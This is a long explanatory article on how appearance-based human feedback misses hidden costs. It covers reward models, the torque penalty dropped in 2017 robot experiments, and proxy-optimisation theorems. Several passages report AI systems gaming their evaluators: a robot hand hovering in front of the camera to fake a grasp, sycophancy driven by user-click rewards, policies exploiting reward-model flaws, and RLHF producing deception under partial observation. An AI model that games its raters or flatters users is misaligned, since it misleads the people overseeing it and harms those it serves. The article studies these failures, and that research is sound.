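# Costs invisible in rendered output and the limits of appearance-based human feedback

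## How judgements of appearance become a reward

Appearance-based feedback is a way of training or selecting an AI system by asking people to judge what its output looks like. For example, a person watches two clips of a walking robot, reads two chat answers or opens two versions of a web page, and says which is better. The developer then adjusts the system to produce more of what people chose. A *rater* is anyone whose judgements developers use to train, rank or select a system in this way, and the *rendered output* is what the rater sees.

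Raters can only respond to what they notice in the rendered output. They may miss the current a walking robot draws, the wear on its joints, or a security hole in a web page's code. A *hidden cost* is something people care about that the rendered output either does not show or shows in a form that raters do not notice.

In machine learning, a *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which a system chooses its actions. A robot's policy turns sensor readings into motor commands, and a language model's policy turns a prompt into an answer. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trying actions, giving each one a number called the *reward*, and shifting the policy towards actions that received higher rewards. In a video game, the reward can be the score.

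Outside games, somebody has to design the reward, and often nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is hard to write a function of the robot's sensors that is highest when the egg is done, yet any cook can tell by looking in the pan. The team wanted a method for goals that people can recognise even when they cannot demonstrate them or write them down. They trained a simulated hopping robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons of short clips, which took less than an hour of human time.

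Text has the same property. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that politeness or tone has no single correct version to copy. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the rater with a program that checks the result, but the program measures quality only narrowly. Developers can also use another AI model as the rater, which is cheaper than a human one. This change alone does not account for hidden costs, because a model that reads only the answer has no more information about the electricity bill than a person does.

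### From choices to numbers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy using predictions of human judgements. Training can take thousands of hours of simulated experience, far more than anyone could review. Developers therefore collect a manageable number of judgements, fit a *reward model* that predicts them, and use that model to score everything else. In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment.

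For language models, Liu and colleagues describe three stages. The developer first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people. Raters then compare pairs of the model's own answers, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning raises the model's expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started, because a model that drifts far enough tends to exploit errors in the reward model.

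Commercial systems combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users who tried the update before launch had seemed to like it, but it made the model noticeably more flattering, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI thought the new reward had probably contributed to the flattery.

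A comparison yields a choice, and reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every output has an unseen score, r, and that raters tend to choose the output with the higher score, more reliably as the gap widens:

P(rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(B) − r(A)

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict who wins. To fit the reward model, the developer starts with the choices and searches for the scores that make them most probable.

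The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a learned reward has no natural zero. More important for hidden costs, the formula doesn't specify what r reflects. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the score represents whatever aspects of the output the rater was using, which makes a reward model a proxy rather than a measuring device.

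### Two gaits

Suppose that a simulated robot might learn either of two gaits, A or B, and that the true value of a gait is the distance covered in metres minus 0.005 times the energy used in joules.

| Gait | Distance | Energy | Value on distance alone | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 m | 100 J | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 3.1 m | 300 J | 3.1 | 1.6 |

A rater who watches a video sees the distance but not the energy used. This rater puts B ahead by 0.1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.525 of choosing B. A rater who saw everything would put A ahead by 0.9 and choose A with probability 0.71. The two raters may have the same values and differ only in what they could see.

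More labels make the estimate more precise, because statistical error in a Bradley–Terry fit shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. For these two gaits, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.2 after 100 comparisons, too large to tell which gait raters favour, and about 0.02 after 10,000. But the estimate converges to 0.1 in B's favour, whereas the correct difference is 0.9 in A's favour. The discrepancy of 1.0 equals the missing energy penalty, 0.005 times the extra 200 J, and collecting more labels from the same video will not reduce it.

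Feeding the energy reading to the reward model also doesn't help much if the raters still see only the video. With just these two gaits, a reward of 0.0005 *per joule used*, and nothing for distance, would fit the choices perfectly, because 200 J times 0.0005 is also 0.1. The reward model would then reward the robot for wasting energy. A wide enough variety of gaits would rule that out, but the penalty for energy use would settle at zero, since the raters' choices never depended on it.

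Training can turn the raters' slight preference for gait B, a probability of 0.525, into a much stronger preference in the policy. Under the standard RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies its starting probability for each output by e^(r/τ), where r is the output's reward and τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. If the robot starts out using both gaits equally often, it ends up using B 73% of the time when τ = 0.1 and more than 99% of the time when τ = 0.02, although B takes three times the energy for an extra 10 centimetres. An omitted cost can grow much further when the policy can search a whole range of gaits instead of two.

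*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues that developers should control the unobserved factors behind preferences when they collect the data, rather than gather preferences passively. The paper is about users' unstated aims, but its advice also applies here. It would help to label each clip with an energy reading and to choose pairs in which the energy varies.

Reward models also have more ordinary faults, where they fit raters' judgements badly even though the raters saw what they needed to see. Extra data should work better against these faults, but results are mixed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers retrained a reward model on examples aimed at its known flaws, then trained a policy against it. The reward kept climbing while scores on a separate evaluation, MindEval, rose and then fell, as they had before.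 The policy mostly exploited new flaws.

### Four ways a cost stays hidden

The display does not show the energy used in the gait example. Raters also could not see the torques in the 2017 robot tasks, so the experimenters stopped penalising torque. Researchers call the rater's position *partial observation* because the rater sees only part of what happened and has to guess the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this mathematically and argues that RLHF under these conditions can produce deception.

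Some evidence suggests that the unseen part is often the part that matters. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asked people about 23 kinds of failure by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. A social blunder appears in the agent's reply, whereas an agent can get around a security control where the user never looks. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, and their ratings show what they think they would miss.

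Raters also fail to notice some costs that are on the display, so putting a meter in the frame does not guarantee that they will notice what it shows. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which Harvard researchers asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

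Readers also miss errors in text. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in AI-written explanations of moral judgements and asked 800 people, one explanation each, whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Readers flagged 69% of the explanations with a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the explanations with no planted error, so some of the correct flags were probably luck. A confident tone cut the odds of flagging an error by roughly 40%. These readers were asked directly about errors, whereas a rater who only has to say which answer is better has less reason to look for them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that factual errors had little effect on overall quality scores, far less than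 refusals to answer.

A cost can also arise after the judgement, when no display could have included it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on feedback that a language model, playing the customer, gave at the end of the conversation. People then used the assistant to choose products whose features were hidden from them. On a five-point scale, they rated it 3.74 on the spot, but 2.65 once they learned whether their purchase met their requirements. The regret rate, measured by asking buyers whether they would keep or return the item, was 64%. A second version, trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome, was rated almost the same on the spot (3.69), but its rating afterwards was 3.71 and its regret rate was 23%. The assistant was a small Llama 3 model, well behind current ones, but a more capable model does not fix the problem, which lies in the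 timing of the feedback.

Finally, a response may harm someone other than the rater. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those given the flattering version rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, but were afterwards about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The other person in the conflict, who might have received that apology, did not rate the responses. The study measured intentions and did not track what happened to the relationships. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and the same drop in willingness to repair.

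These categories overlap. For example, the energy a data centre uses to produce a chat answer does not appear on the screen, and much of the burden falls on people who never read the answer.

### Mistakes and accepted costs

Some bad labels are random slips rather than signs of a hidden cost, as when a tired rater presses the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that raters answer at random in 10% of comparisons. For the rater who sees both distance and energy, this lowers the probability of choosing A from 0.71 to 0.69. Random slips move the probability towards one half but never past it, so the right order still emerges with enough labels. A hidden cost, by contrast, pushes every rater in the same direction. This is also why an error that readers overlook whenever the tone is confident counts as a hidden cost. Each oversight looks like a slip, but training can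 teach the model to produce that tone.

Raters also see some costs and accept them. Gait B goes 0.1 m further for 200 J more, so a rater who values a joule at less than 0.0005 m should choose B even with the energy meter in view. This rater disagrees with the example's valuation of 0.005 m per joule, but has not made an error or missed the cost. In the data, the label looks the same as one for B from a rater who saw only the video. The developer can distinguish the two by showing the meter and asking again. If the rater switches, the cost was hidden. If the rater still chooses B after reading the meter, the developer has learned that the rater values a joule at less than 0.0005 m.

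## The torque penalty in the 2017 robot experiments

The invented gaits have a real precedent in the experiments Christiano and colleagues ran in 2017 to test their method. They began with tasks that already had a reward function, so they could check their results against it. Eight of these tasks used simulated robots from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test problems, with physics computed by the MuJoCo simulator. The robots are simple. Hopper has one leg, Half-Cheetah is a flat two-legged runner, Ant has four legs, and Swimmer is a chain of three links. The others are a walker, a two-jointed arm that reaches for a dot, and two pole-balancing tasks. The team wanted to know how well a policy could do if it never received the built-in reward and had to learn from people choosing between video clips.

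### Seven hundred choices per robot

A rater saw two clips, each about a second and a half long, and could pick one, click "tie" or click "can't tell". Each choice took three to five seconds on average, so the 700 comparisons for one robot took less than an hour. Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, though one of the researchers labelled the clips for Half-Cheetah and the reaching arm because time was short. A quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained robot. The team collected the rest during training, favouring pairs of clips for which three copies of the reward model made different predictions.

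The contractors worked from a short guide, with instructions to pick the clip in which better things happened and to judge only "events you actually witness in the clip." The guide also had a line or two for each robot. Half-Cheetah should move right as fast as possible. Hopper should also move right, with height as the tiebreaker. For Ant, standing upright came first and speed second. The guide did not mention effort, smoothness or strain on the joints.

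The rule about witnessed events is sensible because clips start in mid-stride, and raters who guessed at what had happened beforehand would have produced inconsistent labels. But it also excludes any cost that a rater would have to infer.

### The deleted penalty

Gym's own rewards did include such a cost. Torque is the turning force that a motor applies at a joint, and in these tasks the policy's actions are torque commands. For the running and swimming robots, the core of the reward at each time step is:

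reward = forward speed − w × (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the commands to the robot's n motors, each between −1 and 1, and w is the weight on the torque penalty. Because the commands are squared, doubling one quadruples its penalty. Hopper and Ant also receive a bonus for staying in a healthy posture, and Ant has a small penalty for hard contact.

Christiano and colleagues reported removing the torque terms in two sentences of Appendix A.1. They reasoned that because "torques are not directly visible to a human supervisor", the standard rewards represented human preferences poorly.

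How much they removed depends on the robot. The weights below come from the *Ant*, *Half Cheetah*, *Hopper* and *Swimmer* pages of Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Gym. The last column gives the penalty when every motor is at its limit.

| Robot | Motors | Weight w | Penalty at full torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Half-Cheetah | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Hopper | 3 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
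| Swimmer | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

These weights seem to have changed little since the experiments. *EPOpt* (2016), a paper on making policies robust to changes in the robot, gives the same 0.001 for Hopper, and *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) still uses 0.001 for Hopper and 0.1 for Half-Cheetah. The weight for the reaching arm is less clear, because Gymnasium's *Reacher* page now lists 0.1, while an older Gymnasium page subtracts the squared torques unscaled, equivalent to a weight of 1.

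One metre per second of speed earns one point, so the penalties can be expressed as speeds. If Half-Cheetah goes from half torque to full torque on all six joints, its penalty rises by 0.45. Under Gym's reward, the change is worthwhile only if the robot runs at least 0.45 metres per second faster. For the same change, Ant would have to run 3 metres per second faster. Hopper would need only about 2 millimetres per second, so removing its penalty made almost no difference. Under the contractors' guide, any visible gain in speed was enough to justify the change for Half-Cheetah, whatever the torque.

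The original weights, however, were not measurements. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016), an earlier set of test problems, uses the same kind of penalty with a weight of 0.005 for both Ant and Swimmer. That is a hundredth of Gym's weight for Ant and fifty times its weight for Swimmer. In *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the Farama Foundation, which now maintains the robots, describes them as unrealistic designs from around 2012. It advises users who load a model of a real robot to start with a torque weight of zero while prototyping and raise it as needed. Its examples use 0.001 for one four-legged robot and 0.05 for a smaller one.

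### What torque costs on a real robot

An electric motor draws current to produce torque, and the current heats the motor's windings roughly in proportion to the square of the torque. The penalty on squared torque is therefore a crude estimate of wasted heat. A motor holding a bent knee in place draws current even though nothing moves, so two robots can stand in the same pose on video and use quite different amounts of power, depending on how hard their joints work against each other.

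The torque penalty leaves out much, including friction and a motor's mechanical power, which is torque multiplied by joint speed. Some simulators add a separate term for this kind of cost. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares three versions of a running humanoid, two of which have an "electricity" cost in addition to the control cost.

*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes training a small four-legged robot with a single penalty on estimated power loss in watts, instead of the usual separate penalties on torque, joint speed and joint acceleration. The researchers found the single term easier to tune, and most of the policies trained with it were more efficient than the one trained with the three penalties. With no power penalty, the robot lost 17.7 watts and missed its target speed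 by 0.079 metres per second on average. With the strongest penalty shown, it lost 13.7 watts and missed by 0.092. The penalty cut power loss by nearly a quarter and increased the speed error by 0.013 metres per second, or about two centimetres over a clip of a second and a half. A rater comparing the two clips would probably not notice the difference in speed and could not see the difference in power loss.

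Aggressive movements also wear out hardware. *RealAnt* (2020) presents a cheap physical version of the Ant robot, designed to survive reinforcement learning because the aggressive movements a policy tries out can break plastic gears. Trained policies can also cause wear after exploration ends. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) describe how policies trained on task reward alone often switch the motors between extremes at high frequency, a pattern known as bang-bang control. This can earn the most reward in simulation, but on a physical machine it wastes energy and wears out parts.

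The word "directly" in the appendix matters because raters can see some consequences of torque, such as the tremble that rapid switching may produce on video. But a tremble is a weak clue to what the motors are doing, and the guide gave contractors no reason to mark a robot down for it.

### What the reward model could have learned

The reward model had more information than the raters. It took the robot's actions as input along with its observations, so its input included the torques. A network of its size, two layers of 64 units, could have learned at least a rough version of the squared penalty and scored a gait higher for reaching the same speed with less torque.

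The labels gave the reward model no direct reason to penalize torque, and some were evidence against a penalty. The team instructed raters to click "tie" when two clips looked about the same, and recorded each tie as an even split. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model fits an even split best when it gives both clips the same reward. If one robot had used three times the torque of the other, a tie was therefore evidence that the extra torque should not lower the reward. A "can't tell" would have been neutral, because the team left those comparisons out of the data, but the instructions reserved that button for clips that a rater found confusing or hard to evaluate.

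Indirect evidence of torque could have led the reward model to favour either low or high torque. A robot that thrashes may also fall over, and raters would mark it down for falling. A robot that runs faster may also push harder, so the reward model could come to favour high torque, much as it could come to reward wasted joules in the example of the two gaits. The paper has no torque figures, so readers cannot tell from it which effect was stronger.

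Christiano and colleagues wrote that with 700 labels, their method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks. They compared training on human choices, on choices generated by a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, and on the true reward itself. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's labels to equally efficient, except on one robot, where they did better. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of five, so small gaps between the curves mean little.

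But the "true reward" no longer included torque. A policy that ran equally well with twice the torque would have received the same score. The near-match is good evidence that people can teach a robot to run by watching it, but it gives no information about how hard the motors were working.

Ant was the robot on which people beat the program. The researchers attributed this to the guide's instruction to prefer an upright robot, which turned out to be a useful hint during training. So the human labels did best on something that the guide mentioned and the video showed. Ant also had by far the largest Gym torque penalty of the four robots in the table.

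### A fair test, and a missing cost

The removal is easy to defend as an experimental decision. The team wanted to test whether a policy could recover a goal from people's choices. If they had kept torque in the score, they would have marked the method down for lacking information it was never given, and they could predict that failure without running the experiment. The simulated robots had no batteries to drain or gears to strip, and the weights were arbitrary. The team also disclosed the change, so readers could take it into account.

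Gym normally ends an episode when certain robots fall over, which gives away part of the goal, so the team also replaced this ending with a penalty that the policy had to learn about. In a second set of experiments, on seven Atari games, they covered the score with a black rectangle, because a reward model that could read the score would need little feedback from the raters. They also blanked out the count of enemy ships in one game and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro.

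Speed in Enduro, unlike torque in the robot tasks, is visible without an instrument because the other cars fall behind. The experimenters removed the speedometer from the screen so that the system would have to learn from what happened in the game, and learning did not suffer much. Raters tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, and the policy trained on their choices outperformed one trained on the game's score.

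The reason given in the appendix is badly worded because it treats a preference that the raters could not express as one that people do not have. According to the appendix, rewards with torque penalties do not represent "human preferences over trajectories" well. Yet the same paper defines a trajectory segment as a sequence of observations *and actions*, and the actions are the torques. The raters gave preferences only over videos. Someone who has to pay for replacement gearboxes has a preference about torque even if a video doesn't show it.

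The choice matters more because other researchers have made it too. *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (2022), which presents a method for labelling many robot states at once, also dropped the MuJoCo torque penalties because they "aren't apparent to a human". This is reasonable in a benchmark, for the same reasons as in the 2017 experiments. The risk comes when someone applies the same approach to a physical machine, where leaving out the penalty can lead to overheating and broken parts.

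The team could have reported the torque and still kept the test fair. A later variant of Half-Cheetah, MO-Gymnasium's *mo halfcheetah*, returns forward speed and control cost as two separate numbers, which users can combine with weights of 1.0 and 0.1 to recover the original reward. Reporting such numbers alongside the 2017 results would have shown whether learning from video made the robots more wasteful, without changing what the policies learned.

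Even with the penalty put back, the experiments would still have needed human raters. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023) compared robot hands trained with hand-written penalties on torque and energy to hands trained on human preferences. The penalties were not enough to make the movements look human. Human ratings and torque penalties measure different things, and a robot that has to work near people may need both.

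Even a designer who can read every torque may not penalise it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the research, includes a reward function that the team wrote by hand to make Hopper do a backflip. One term multiplies each motor command by the speed of its joint and adds up the results, which gives a measure of mechanical power. The term has a positive sign, so while the robot is rolling backwards, more power earns more reward. This makes sense for a backflip because the leg has to push off hard. The team spent two hours writing the function and thought the resulting flip was much less elegant than the one trained on human choices.

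### The hand in front of the camera

The same post describes a different failure. The team wanted a simulated robot to grasp an object, and raters judged its attempts from video. The robot instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp.

The illusion works because video is flat, so a hand hovering in front of a ball can cover much the same part of the picture as a hand closed around it. If raters approve of both, the reward model gives both a high score, and training favors whichever is easier to produce. That is probably hovering, since it needs no contact with the ball. OpenAI described such policies as tricking the evaluators, but the process doesn't require any intention to deceive. The team concluded more broadly that the algorithm is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct".

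The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for raters to judge depth. According to the post, this addressed "this particular problem". The post does not give success rates before and after the change, or mention whether the policy later found another angle that worked.

White lines would not have helped people judge torque. They could reveal the gap between the hand and the object because the gap was present in the simulated scene but hard to see from the camera's position. A second camera to the side would also have shown it. Cameras can't show the current in a motor, which has to come from a sensor or from the robot's own commands.

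The raters also made different kinds of mistakes. Those watching the hand misjudged whether it had grasped the object, which was what they had been asked to judge, while those watching Half-Cheetah could judge its speed correctly without judging its torque at all. The grasping failure is easier to catch because a developer can test the task itself by raising the arm and checking whether the object comes with it. An equivalent test would time Half-Cheetah over ten metres, but it could run an excellent time with a gait that used twice the necessary torque.

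## What happens to a cost the reward leaves out

Leaving torque out of a reward does not by itself make a robot use more of it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) built a mathematical model of when such omissions do serious damage. The damage depends largely on whether the omitted quantity competes for resources with the quantities the reward includes.

### Attributes on a shared budget

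In the model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers called attributes. People want every attribute to be high, so a hidden cost has to be listed as a quantity that falls as the cost rises, such as battery charge remaining instead of energy used. A utility function, U, combines the attributes into one number that measures how good the state is.

The designer can't list everything that matters, so the system optimises a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for U that depends on only some of the attributes. The other attributes are called *unmentioned*.

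Each attribute has a lower bound, and all the attributes draw on the same limited resources. Raising any attribute uses some of those resources, and lowering it frees some. The system can take any path through the states that the resource limit allows, as long as the proxy reward eventually reaches its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. User attention and screen space are limited, so A² + B² + C² + D² can be at most 100. The designers use A + B as the proxy because revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

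The paper's recommender starts with a random or chronological ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being. Suppose that it starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), that no attribute can fall below zero, and that A and B rise together while C and D fall together:

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
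| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility peaks at 20, the most the budget allows, and ends below where it started, because the diversity lost for each unit of revenue gained keeps growing. At the start, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by about a seventh as much. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the loss equals the gain, and at (7, 7, 1, 1) it is seven times the gain.

Early gains in the proxy are misleading because utility also rises over the first two-thirds of the proxy's climb. If the designers surveyed users when the proxy stood at 2, 6 and 10, they would find people happier each time and would have good reason to trust the proxy. Over the next 4 points of proxy reward, utility loses everything it had gained, and over the last 0.14 points it falls by nearly 2 points. The proxy rises throughout, so the designers can't find the turning point by watching it.

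The paper's simulation shows the same rise and fall, and utility ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy includes. The number of attributes left out also matters. With the budget and starting point above, a proxy based on revenue alone would end with a utility of 10, while one that weighted any three attributes equally would end at 17.3, which is above the starting level. These are toy numbers, and real recommender systems may not follow such a curve.

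### The two theorems

Theorem 1 covers the end point. If optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound in that state.

The proof starts by supposing that the system has settled on a state where an attribute the proxy reward omits is still above its lower bound. Lowering that attribute slightly frees some of the budget without changing the proxy reward. Using the freed budget on an attribute the proxy includes raises the proxy reward, so the earlier state wasn't the best one available, and the system can't have settled there. At (7, 7, 1, 1), for example, cutting well-being from 1 to 0 frees enough of the budget to raise revenue from 7 to 7.07.

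An attribute's lower bound may be tolerable, so reaching it is not always a disaster. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The first is that changing the world in any one direction must eventually either break the budget or push utility below any given level. Formally, the set of states within budget and at or above that level is compact. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. When both hold, optimising any fixed proxy that leaves something out eventually drives utility to any chosen level or lower.

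Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the first condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the attribute's level and C measures how much of the budget a state uses. In the recommender example, the sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), which is 0.5 for an attribute at 1 and 0.07 for an attribute at 7. If sensitivities shrink towards zero as attributes grow, the first condition holds, given some technical assumptions.

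The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that Theorem 2 is weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that outcomes would get very bad *if* an attribute the proxy omits could fall far enough, and sometimes it can't. In Neth's two-attribute example, utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither attribute can go below zero, and the budget constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Optimisation ends at about (4.25, 0). Utility falls by 1.75 if the starting point was (3, 3), but rises by 0.25 if it was (2, 2).

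The same thing can happen with robots. The torque penalty in Gym's reward for Half-Cheetah could never exceed 0.6 per time step, so a policy that ignored torque would still have scored higher if doing so made it run more than 0.6 metres per second faster. The worst case is worse for a physical robot, because a gearbox can break.

Neth also objects that the compactness condition rules out any utility function with a floor, although a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's replacement condition, which is easier to check against a real case, is that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. If this holds, Theorem 1 guarantees an eventual loss. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The recommender example fails it, since a site with no diversity and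 5.77 of each other attribute would have a utility of 17.3, above the initial 16. The site still ends up worse off because optimisation removes diversity and well-being together.

### Drift and trade-off

In the model, lowering an attribute that the proxy omits always frees resources for something it includes. Real hidden costs don't always involve this tradeoff. When a standing robot's joints work against each other, they waste energy without improving anything a rater can see. Pushing harder against the ground also uses energy, but it can make the robot run faster.

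For the standing robot, the reward is *indifferent* to the cost. Training pushes the cost neither up nor down, so it may come out high in one training run and low in the next. For the running robot, there is a *trade-off*, and training improves the appearance by reducing the hidden good. Economists have studied a version of this in employees whose pay depends on only some of their tasks.

The standard RLHF objective from the first section makes the difference precise. Let h be the hidden cost of an output, r its reward, and k = 1/τ the strength of optimisation, where τ is the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. For the best policy at each k, the average hidden cost changes at the rate:

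d(average h)/dk = Cov(h, r)

Cov(h, r) is the covariance of cost and reward among the outputs that the policy currently produces. It is positive if outputs with higher rewards tend to have higher costs, in which case more optimisation increases the average hidden cost. If cost and reward are statistically independent, the average does not change, however much the developer optimises.

The two gaits from the first section illustrate a trade-off. Gait B goes slightly further than gait A but uses 300 J instead of 100 J. A robot that starts with an even mix of the two uses 200 J on average. Training raises that average to 246 J with τ = 0.1 and to 299 J with τ = 0.02. If the energy figures were swapped, the same training would lower the average to 154 J and 101 J respectively, even though the reward leaves out energy use.

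A developer can look for the difference by measuring the cost at several points in training and over several runs. A cost that rises with the reward suggests a trade-off, while one that varies without a trend suggests that the reward doesn't depend on it. Without a trade-off, even a small penalty on the measured cost can remove the waste, because removing it doesn't make the visible result worse. A trade-off needs a penalty large enough to outweigh the visible gain, and the output will look somewhat worse afterwards. The Solo12 robot in the previous section seems closer to the case without a trade-off, since the power penalty barely changed its speed.

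### When the loss doesn't arrive

The most important assumption is the shared budget. If the recommender site paid its moderators from a fund that the ranking system couldn't touch, cutting their work would free no money for advertising. The proof of Theorem 1 would then fail at the step that uses the freed budget to increase proxy reward. Well-being might still fall, but not because of the optimisation.

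The theorems also describe the long run, and developers can stop optimising before then. In the recommender example, the best time to stop is when the proxy reaches 10. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a general version of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can convey about what people want, there is some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation that beats the best policy chosen with no information. The proof requires that some of those uninformed policies turn out better than others. It shows that a good stopping point exists, but not how to find it.

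When a cost is hidden, it is hard to know when to stop optimising. Neth considers a simple rule of optimising until things start getting worse and then stopping. The rule requires someone who can tell whether things are getting worse, but the damage may show up late or have some other cause. A person watching videos of a robot would not notice its gearbox wearing out until it failed.

The model also assumes that attributes the proxy doesn't mention have no effect on it. But raters may guess at what they can't see, and their guesses can affect the reward. Even if they don't guess, rewarding appearance can preserve a hidden good quality that happens to correlate with it.

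### Energy and natural-looking gaits

Walking robots provide an example. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a simulated copy of the Unitree A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot, and then ran the policies on the physical machine. They did not program any gait or give the robot animal movements to copy. The reward had a term for moving straight ahead at a target speed, a bonus for staying upright, and a penalty for estimated energy use:

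energy penalty = 0.04 × (τ₁ω₁ + τ₂ω₂ + … + τ₁₂ω₁₂)

In this formula τᵢ is the torque at joint i and ωᵢ is the joint's speed, so each product is a motor's mechanical power.

With an energy penalty in the reward, the robot learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second, trot at 0.9 and bounce at 1.5. When it bounced, all four feet were off the ground for about half of each cycle. Sheep and horses change gait in a similar order as they speed up. Without the penalty, the robot tapped its feet rapidly against the ground under every policy, which looks unnatural and can burn out the motors.

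The energy penalty also reduced torque, sudden changes in torque, foot slip and joint speed during training, even though the reward had no separate penalties for these costs.

Fu and colleagues did not use human raters, but their results suggest that a rater who dislikes frantic tapping would unknowingly steer a robot away from one large waste of energy. The covariance between cost and reward would then be negative.

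That protection has limits. In the same paper, the researchers compared their learned policies with a conventional controller that followed hand-specified patterns of footfall. In simulation, both methods walked recognisably at about 0.36 metres per second, but the conventional controller used 87.0 units of energy per metre, almost three times the learned policy's 30.7. The need to look good ruled out the tapping gait, but gaits with an ordinary walking pattern could still differ widely in energy use. At the bouncing speed the gap nearly vanished, with 93.9 units against 90.7.

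The link between efficiency and natural movement also depended on the terrain used in training. The successful policies trained on slightly uneven terrain. On perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs produced tilted, unstable gaits despite the energy penalty. The energy penalty also does not cover every cost. Fu and colleagues note that on rough terrain a developer can add a penalty on ground impacts to limit wear. Their energy estimate also omits the current a motor draws while holding a load still, because the penalty is zero when the motor's speed is zero.

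### Changing the proxy, or freezing the rest

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to forbid the system from changing attributes the proxy leaves out. Every gain in proxy reward is then a gain in utility, provided the proxy correctly reflects the value of the attributes it includes, given the current levels of the others.

This prevents the loss in the recommender example, but it also prevents any improvement. Diversity and well-being, frozen at 7 each, take up 98 of the 100 units of budget, and revenue and engagement are already as high as the remaining 2 units allow. Utility stays at 16, although 20 is possible. This is also difficult in practice, because a system has to avoid changing things that nobody has listed for it.

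The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At each step the designer includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, the ones where a unit of budget currently does the most good. At (1, 1, 7, 7) those are revenue and engagement, so A + B is the right first proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and the designer should stop. The mistake in the original example was to keep using A + B after that point.

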